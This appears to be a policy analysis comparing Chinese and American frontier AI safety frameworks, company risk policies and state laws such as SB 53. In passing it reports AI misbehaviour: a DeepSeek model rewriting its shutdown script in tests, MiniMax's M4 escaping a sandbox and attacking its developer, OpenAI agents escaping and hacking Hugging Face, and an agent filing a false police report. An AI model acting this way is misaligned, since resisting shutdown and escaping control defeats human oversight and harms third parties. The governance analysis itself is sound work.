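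In security guidance published in March, AIIA told organisations to monitor the agent for abnormal behaviour in real time, and to shut it down and trace the cause as soon as they found a problem. The alliance also began to collect good practices from cloud providers and to run security tests. Starting with cloud companies makes sense because a few of them can change the default settings for many users.

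AIIA had already led a separate set of commitments on agent safety, which thirteen companies signed in early February. An alliance can evidently respond to a new product within weeks, whereas the national standard on chatbots took almost a year to go from first draft to final text. But AIIA could only advise, while central regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw in state-owned enterprises and government agencies to keep it out of sensitive systems.

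### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, is the most detailed Chinese text on catastrophic risk from outside government. It is a model framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, neither of which is an industry alliance or a commercial developer. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

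A developer using its yellow lines (early warnings) and red lines (limits) would go through these steps:

1. Before training, predict what the model will be able to do, using scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training).
2. Test the finished model for each danger before release.
3. If the model approaches a yellow line, add safeguards and oversight before going further.
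4. If it crosses a red line, restrict its release or further development.
5. Keep monitoring the model after release.

The framework therefore ties test results to decisions, which the AIIA commitments do not. The laboratory and Concordia AI assessed 18 Chinese and foreign models and published the results, showing that the tests can be run. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, for some of this work.

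No company has to follow the framework, however, because its two publishers have no authority over other developers and nobody signed it. If Alibaba released a model beyond a red line, it would not be breaking a promise. A company could commit itself by announcing that it will follow the framework or by copying the thresholds into its own policy. The obligation would then come from the company and be as strong as its other promises.

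The state could also take it up. In March 2026 the standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety led by Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The laboratory's methods now have a direct route into national standards. However, the priorities TC260 published in April included agent safety, guardrails and the grading of AI applications, but not tests for the dangerous capabilities behind the Shanghai red lines.

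## What have Chinese developers committed to in their own documents?

In mid-2026 Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no framework of their own comparable to the Shanghai one. Test results were scarce too. Concordia AI counted three developers out of thirteen with published risk evaluations. That count is probably at least a year old, because Zhang and colleagues, who cite it, have evidence on company frameworks only up to December 2025. There seems to be no newer count.

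Since mid-2026 DeepSeek has published a risk policy, and other developers have delayed releases or removed dangerous skills from their models.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek's 12-page December policy covers two channels, the release of model weights and access through a website or API, and DeepSeek assesses the risks of each separately. The document is titled a "summary", so a longer internal version may exist. The fullest account of the policy is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

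The policy's four "systemic" risks are cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu explains that DeepSeek worries about cyber and biological attacks because AI reduces the skill an attacker needs.

For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They then place the model in one of three tiers for that risk by comparing it with other companies' models, so a model can be in a low tier for chemistry and a high one for hacking.

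| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without the online service's filters; approval by the ethics committee. DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
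| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis showing a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; approval by the ethics committee |

A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with a level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek will not release the model. It can pause, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

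The policy meets the definition of a frontier safety framework, but DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released. If a rival published the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, DeepSeek's next model could be almost as capable and still count as L1. DeepSeek could then release that model's weights without a red-line analysis or a committee vote. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology would not change, because it is defined by what a model can help someone do.

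A reasonable argument for a relative threshold is that a model adds little danger if anyone can already download a more dangerous one. But many small additions can make a dangerous capability cheaper to obtain and easier to find. DeepSeek seems aware of this, since its risk estimates must include a model's cumulative and marginal contributions to a danger, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. It is unclear whether a high cumulative risk could move a model into a higher tier.

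The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. The committee both implements the policy and supervises its implementation, so nobody outside the company has to agree that an L3 model has a large enough margin. 刘 doubts whether developers will keep promises of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

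DeepSeek says it will publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every release of a general-purpose model. Each card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risks covered, summarise the results and give the reasons for the release decision. Outsiders can check this commitment fairly easily by looking for these items in each card.

The two channels do not cover models that DeepSeek uses only in-house. The company promises to protect its model weights from theft, but 程 describes no tier or committee vote for an unreleased model that helps DeepSeek's own researchers.

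### An outside assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A week before it published the policy, DeepSeek received an outside assessment of its V4 Pro model that shows how the tiers might work. It had hired Concordia AI to do the testing, on good terms for a paid evaluation. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed on payment in advance, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings.

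The testers compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. They found that:

- V4 Pro can help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- It beats human baselines on some biology tests and may help with practical tasks such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed.
- It has only a limited ability to copy or improve itself. In the relevant shutdown tests without guardrails, however, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of cases. With guardrails the figure was 12%.
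- When attackers adapted their methods to get around its safety training, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

The shutdown figures need caution, because the model often recognised that it was in a test.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested. If DeepSeek's evaluators agreed, V4 Pro would be L1 for every risk, and the company could release its weights without the committee's approval. The model would still have to pass the ordinary safety assessments, but its tier would not reflect how easily attackers got past its safeguards. Concordia AI similarly warns that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities is not necessarily safer to deploy.

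Concordia AI tested the model through an API, without access to its internals. People who download the weights can retrain a model to remove its refusals, so API tests probably understate what a determined attacker could do. DeepSeek's own tests probably understate it too if DeepSeek only switches off the filters.

### Does the policy answer Chinese or European rules?

DeepSeek's use of the term "systemic risk" suggests European influence. The EU's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy concerns "high-impact dual-use capabilities". DeepSeek's four risks nearly match those in the EU's code of practice, which also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. But according to IT之家, DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" interchangeably, so the wording may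 have no legal purpose.

DeepSeek would have a reason to care about European law. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models must address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). DeepSeek's list does not include threats to fundamental rights. 张 (2026) writes in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* that releasing weights openly does not exempt a frontier Chinese model from these duties. 张 also notes that Chinese model developers were not among the signatories of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content.

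DeepSeek's arrangements for responsibility look less like those the EU's safety code requires. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (DG CNECT, 2026) sets out four kinds of responsibility that a company's framework must explain how it divides: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe only the one committee.

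That committee looks more like a response to Chinese rules. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people. The three tiers also fit the direction of Chinese policy. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that officials are moving towards free release for models with basic capabilities, security review for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive ones.

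A third possible source is version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (2026), an article on Sina Finance, reports that DeepSeek drew on it. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so the claim needs confirmation from DeepSeek's policy itself.

程 mentions no law or commitment that DeepSeek cites as the basis for its policy, but the policy may still cite one. It is therefore unclear whether DeepSeek wrote it to satisfy Chinese rules, European rules or neither. If DeepSeek offered the policy to the EU's AI Office as evidence of compliance, regulators could examine it and hold the company to it. Otherwise, the policy is a company promise that DeepSeek can change.

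### Staged and restricted releases

Other developers have held back models or capabilities without publishing a framework. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September. The weights were available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before it loses control of the weights, but Z.ai did this for one model and is not obliged to do it again.

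When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments but had kept general coding skills. Unlike a filter on a website, this protection remains when someone downloads the weights. It may not be very strong, since a model that codes well could still learn to hack, and anyone who downloads it could train it on the missing material.

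Moonshot also aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This is closer to a commitment than anything Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, because it applies to future models. But it is weaker than a promise, and Moonshot named no test for whether a model would extend the frontier. Like DeepSeek's tiers, the threshold also moves when other companies release stronger models.

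MiniMax went further with M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported on 8 December that the company had left some capabilities out of the public version and would offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. During testing, M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks, escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax responded by strengthening its internal defences. A safety framework should prepare a company for such results, but the account covers only how MiniMax handled M4 and describes no rule for later models.

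Some of this restraint may come from the state. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release altogether. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had also completed a state registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. MiniMax's decision to share M4's restricted capabilities only within China resembles the top tier that Cheung and Wang describe. There is no direct evidence that officials ordered it, but MiniMax may not have acted alone, even though it made the announcement.

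### Other company documents worth searching

Most Chinese developers still have no framework, so evidence about their safety work is scattered across documents written for other purposes. The main distinction is between statements that bind the company in future and statements that only describe what it has done. For example, "we tested this model for help with pathogens" would only describe what Lantern's developer did, while "we will not release a model until we have run this test" would commit it to running the test before future releases.

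| Document | What it may contain | Duty or practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk policy | Tests, thresholds, release conditions | Duty, until the company changes the policy |
| Model card | One model's test results and limitations | Practice |
| Technical report or journal paper | Training data, safety training, evaluations | Practice |
| Public explanation of the algorithm | How the model works and how the company trained it | Practice |
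| Release announcement | Capabilities the company removed or withheld | Practice, sometimes with an aim for future models |
| Licence or terms of service | Forbidden uses | Mostly duties on users |
| Stock exchange filing | Risk management and compliance with regulations | Practice, with legal liability for false statements |
| Survey answers | Internal procedures | Practice |

Some useful details appear outside pages about safety. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a journal paper's supplement, in which DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 base model only on plain web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. The disclosure is detailed, but it places no limits on the data for later models. DeepSeek also explains to users how its models work on a web page called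 *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. The page's stated purpose is to protect users' right to know and reduce the risks of misuse, but its explanation of training also describes practice rather than making a commitment.

A licence clause that forbids using a model to make weapons binds the person who downloads the model, and the developer can do little if that person ignores it. DeepSeek's policy creates a related duty for the company itself by committing it to cover all four risks in its licences and terms of use. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use the software. Readers can check whether the licences for its next models differ.

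Stock exchange filings may become more useful as more developers go public. Z.ai and MiniMax have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, and Alibaba is listed there and in New York. Investors and regulators can take action over false or misleading statements in a filing, so an account of safety practice in a prospectus deserves more trust than the same words in a blog post. However, a filing that describes safety tests does not oblige the company to continue them.

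Z.ai's answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey have no such legal backing, and describing a procedure in a questionnaire does not commit a company to keeping it.

In October Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. ByteDance's cloud business had already signed the AIIA commitments, which include setting up a specialist safety team, so the department may help to fulfil them. The department's existence alone does not show which dangers its staff must test for or whether they can stop a release.

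## Where do US developers' obligations sit?

American developers also started with documents they wrote themselves, but they now have legal duties too. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 2027. The US has no general federal law on frontier AI safety, but in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic cut off foreign users from two of its models for 18 days.

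### Company frameworks and their revisions

Companies can change the frameworks they write for themselves. Anthropic did so in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework" for reducing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each setting the safeguards required for a given degree of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

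Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has that commitment. The argument for dropping it is that a pause by one company achieves little while its competitors carry on. The new version has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry. Its other main parts are a safety roadmap and a series of risk reports, with rules for when outsiders review them.

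Anthropic has acted on some of its safety commitments. In May 2025, for example, it applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But a pledge to pause demands almost nothing of a company until it has to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before that happened. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. The second conclusion goes too far, given the safeguards Anthropic applied to Opus 4.

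Anthropic lists three later versions of the policy, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have moved in the same direction, as the Future of Life Institute reported. Since April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Like DeepSeek's tiers, this makes one company's precautions depend on what other companies do.

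### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. China's proposed export controls use almost the same number. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, has started to. Most of the law's duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

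Suppose Alder, an imaginary company in Oakland with revenues of $700 million, trains a model that uses 300 billion parameters for every token. With 60 trillion tokens of training data, the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26

That makes Alder a large frontier developer. With 50 trillion tokens the total would be 9 × 10^25, and if Alder had no other large models, SB 53 wouldn't apply to it. The threshold is based on how much computing a model took to train, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, companies will be able to build equally capable models with less computing. Under the law, California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

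SB 53 can apply to foreign developers. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law sets no minimum level of activity in California. A Chinese company as big as Alibaba would easily pass the revenue test, so on paper it would have the same duties as OpenAI if one of its models passed the computing threshold. But a penalty would be harder to collect from a company with few assets in California.

SB 53 deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or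 user. The law does not cover a chatbot that insults people or gets a campus address wrong, although such failures would concern Chinese regulators.

### What SB 53 requires

| Duty | Who has it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use |
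| Keep the framework up to date | Large frontier developers | Review it every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | Due by the time the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model; large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments |
| Report on internal use | Large frontier developers | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
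| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers | Covers statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | No retaliation against covered employees who report serious dangers; large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel |

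The reports on incidents and internal use go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the incident reports are exempt from public-records laws and that the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Outsiders will therefore know more about a company's plans than about how often those plans fail.

The duty to report on internal use has no counterpart in China's Interim Measures. If Alder kept its model in-house to speed up its research, it would still have to explain in its framework how it managed the risk and send summaries of its assessments to the state.

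According to O'Melveny, large developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The maximum for one violation is small for these companies, at about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenues of just over $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

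### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 leaves each company to decide, in its own framework, how dangerous a model may be and which tests it must pass, and then requires the company to follow that framework. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own practices because they have much of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies the means to check what the companies claim. GovAI adds that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53.

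Imagine that Alder's framework includes this promise: before deploying a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, Alder will have outside experts attack its filters for four weeks, and it won't launch until they fail to get through. Nothing in SB 53 made Alder choose four weeks or outside experts. Once the promise is in the framework, though, several things can happen:

1. Alder tests for four weeks, the experts fail to get through, and it launches. It has complied, even if a better test would have found a hole.
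2. Alder launches after one week. It has broken its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.
3. Alder launches after one week and announces that it completed its usual tests. The misleading statement is another violation.
4. Alder changes "four weeks" to "one week" in its framework and then launches. It must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but it needs nobody's permission.

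The main weakness of the arrangement is that California can punish a company for ignoring its promise but not for withdrawing it. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and nothing in the law forbade that. The law does require a company to explain a change publicly, which it would not otherwise have to do.

Companies can also keep the document they write for the state separate from their other promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. If a pledge appears only in the voluntary policy, the company has a good argument that California can't enforce it. The Attorney General could reply that the voluntary policy also fits SB 53's broad definition of a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Either way,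 not every sentence in an American company's safety policy is necessarily legally binding.

Another worry is that legal liability will make frameworks vaguer. If Alder promised "appropriate testing" instead of four weeks of attacks, the Attorney General would struggle to prove a breach, which gives Alder's lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

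In China's standard for chatbots, the state set the 95% refusal threshold that Lantern missed. Lantern's developer can't lower that threshold, but it doesn't concern pathogens. SB 53 addresses the right dangers but lets each company decide how much protection is enough. It also has no equivalent of China's filing procedure.

### An attack outside the law

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack looks like the kind of event that a frontier safety law should cover, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack triggered no duty to disclose under SB 53, and neither did similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta revealed days later.

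The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. It has four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

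The agents got into five customer datasets, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category is the closest fit, but it requires both deception of the developer and evidence of greater catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some categories during the bill's passage to cover only incidents that caused harm. The law therefore did not cover a near miss, when a warning would be most useful.

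In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, thinks it was a mistake to settle for a law that didn't cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it proposed to define as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover a model that broke into its own developer's systems, although OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

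California has since added two laws on AI auditing, which Newsom signed on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for choosing independent verification organisations. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law after that. Both laws regulate auditors, so by themselves they don't oblige Alder to hire one. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

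Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight". Mandatory standards could change the arrangement a great deal, because the state would decide some of what companies must do. But the announcement itself binds no one, and California agencies can adopt binding rules only where a statute gives them the power.

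### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow California's model, with some additions.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Final version signed 27 March 2026; starts 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026; starts 1 January 2027 |
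| Duty to follow a published framework | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law was originally quite different from California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers replaced a definition of large developers based on computing with California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under the final version, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.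 They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power may matter more than the shorter deadline, because detailed rules about what a framework must contain would give New York developers less freedom to set easy requirements for themselves. It is too early to know whether the office will write such rules, since the law isn't in force yet.

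Illinois is the first state to require audits. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. An auditor could discover that Alder had tested its filters for one week instead of the four its framework promised, which the Attorney General might otherwise never learn. But the audit compares what a company did with what it was supposed to do, so if the framework had promised only one week, the auditor could give Alder a clean report.

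Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper notes that from 2027 a developer covered by the law may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. To meet this condition, the developer must file a statement and pay a fee. Unlike under the Chinese filing procedure, it does not have to wait for officials to approve its model.

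*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". That is a fair prediction for the biggest developers, which offer the same models in every state and will find it easiest to follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere. As of December 2026, though, only California's law is in force, and no developer has to be audited until 2028.

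### The federal government

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order on a national policy framework for AI, which President Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

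An executive order can't repeal state laws. A court would have to strike them down, or Congress would have to replace them with a national statute. The order didn't stop New York from finishing its law in March 2026 or Illinois from passing one in July. Developers still have to follow SB 53, though a court or Congress could later remove its duties. California has also prepared for a smaller change by letting its emergency office accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own.

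The United States still had no such national standard for frontier developers in the autumn. Xinhua reports that OpenAI urged Congress in September to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements and that Newsom called for strong national rules. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with the questions SB 53 is meant to answer.

Federal testing of models is still voluntary, including the early access that the executive order of June 2026 encourages.

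The Commerce Department acted much more forcefully that same month. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, as Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. It allowed American citizens to keep using both models, but a company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can hardly comply without cutting off nearly everyone.

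Anthropic complied but said the government's reasoning was wrong. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's reaction to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust in it. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

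While it lasted, the order was more binding than anything in SB 53. It named a company, required it to act immediately and had the force of export control law. But the government had published no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed, so other developers couldn't tell from the order how to avoid a similar one. It seems better to record it as a power the government has used once than as a standing safety obligation.

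The order may still make the federal tests less voluntary in practice. If officials can suspend a model because they distrust its developer, refusing to let them examine the next one looks risky. A company might then agree to testing for much the same reason that Chinese companies follow a recommended standard. This is speculation about motives, though, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others had agreed to voluntary testing anyway.

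### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, not SB 53.

One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but that it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies.

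The other law concerns public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. People usually associate it with problems like pollution. Bonta argues that unsafe experiments endanger everyone with an internet-connected computer, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from them.

According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and heavily redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major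 laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The court has not yet decided the case.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled, and reach a much larger figure. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those orders are probably a greater threat to the company than the penalties.

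The suit is good evidence that American developers can face legal consequences for unsafe development, even before they release a model. It is much weaker evidence that SB 53 works, because the state relied on much older laws. SB 53 might still matter, since a business practice counts as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. The claim about misleading assurances matters most for company policies, because a company that misleads customers about keeping a safety promise can face legal consequences even without SB 53.

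Also in November, four advocacy organisations took the same route and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents such as unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an AI agent sent to the police in Philadelphia. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult.

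Both cases will depend on detailed evidence of what the agents did. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify how to investigate them or what evidence a company must keep. If Alder reported an escape on time and then deleted the agents' logs in a routine clean-up, it might have met its reporting duty but left investigators with little to examine.

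## What goes wrong when a comparison reads only company documents?

California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, whereas Chinese developers submit their test results to regulators confidentially. Suppose a Chinese developer tests its chatbot on thousands of questions, satisfies both the provincial and national offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and publishes nothing about the tests. A comparison based only on company documents would not distinguish it from a developer that had done no testing.

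The AI Safety Index is a good case to study because its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, noticed this problem and tried to correct for it. The institute changed its method twice between summer 2025 and summer 2026, and the Chinese companies' grades rose and then fell.

### How the index works

For each edition, the institute gathers evidence about developers from company documents, research papers, news reports, outside tests of models and a survey of the companies. It sorts the evidence into indicators, such as whether a company runs uplift studies or publishes its whistleblowing policy. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

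Independent experts then grade each company from A+ to F in the domains they know best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 8, with Alibaba Cloud added | 9, with Mistral added |
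| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
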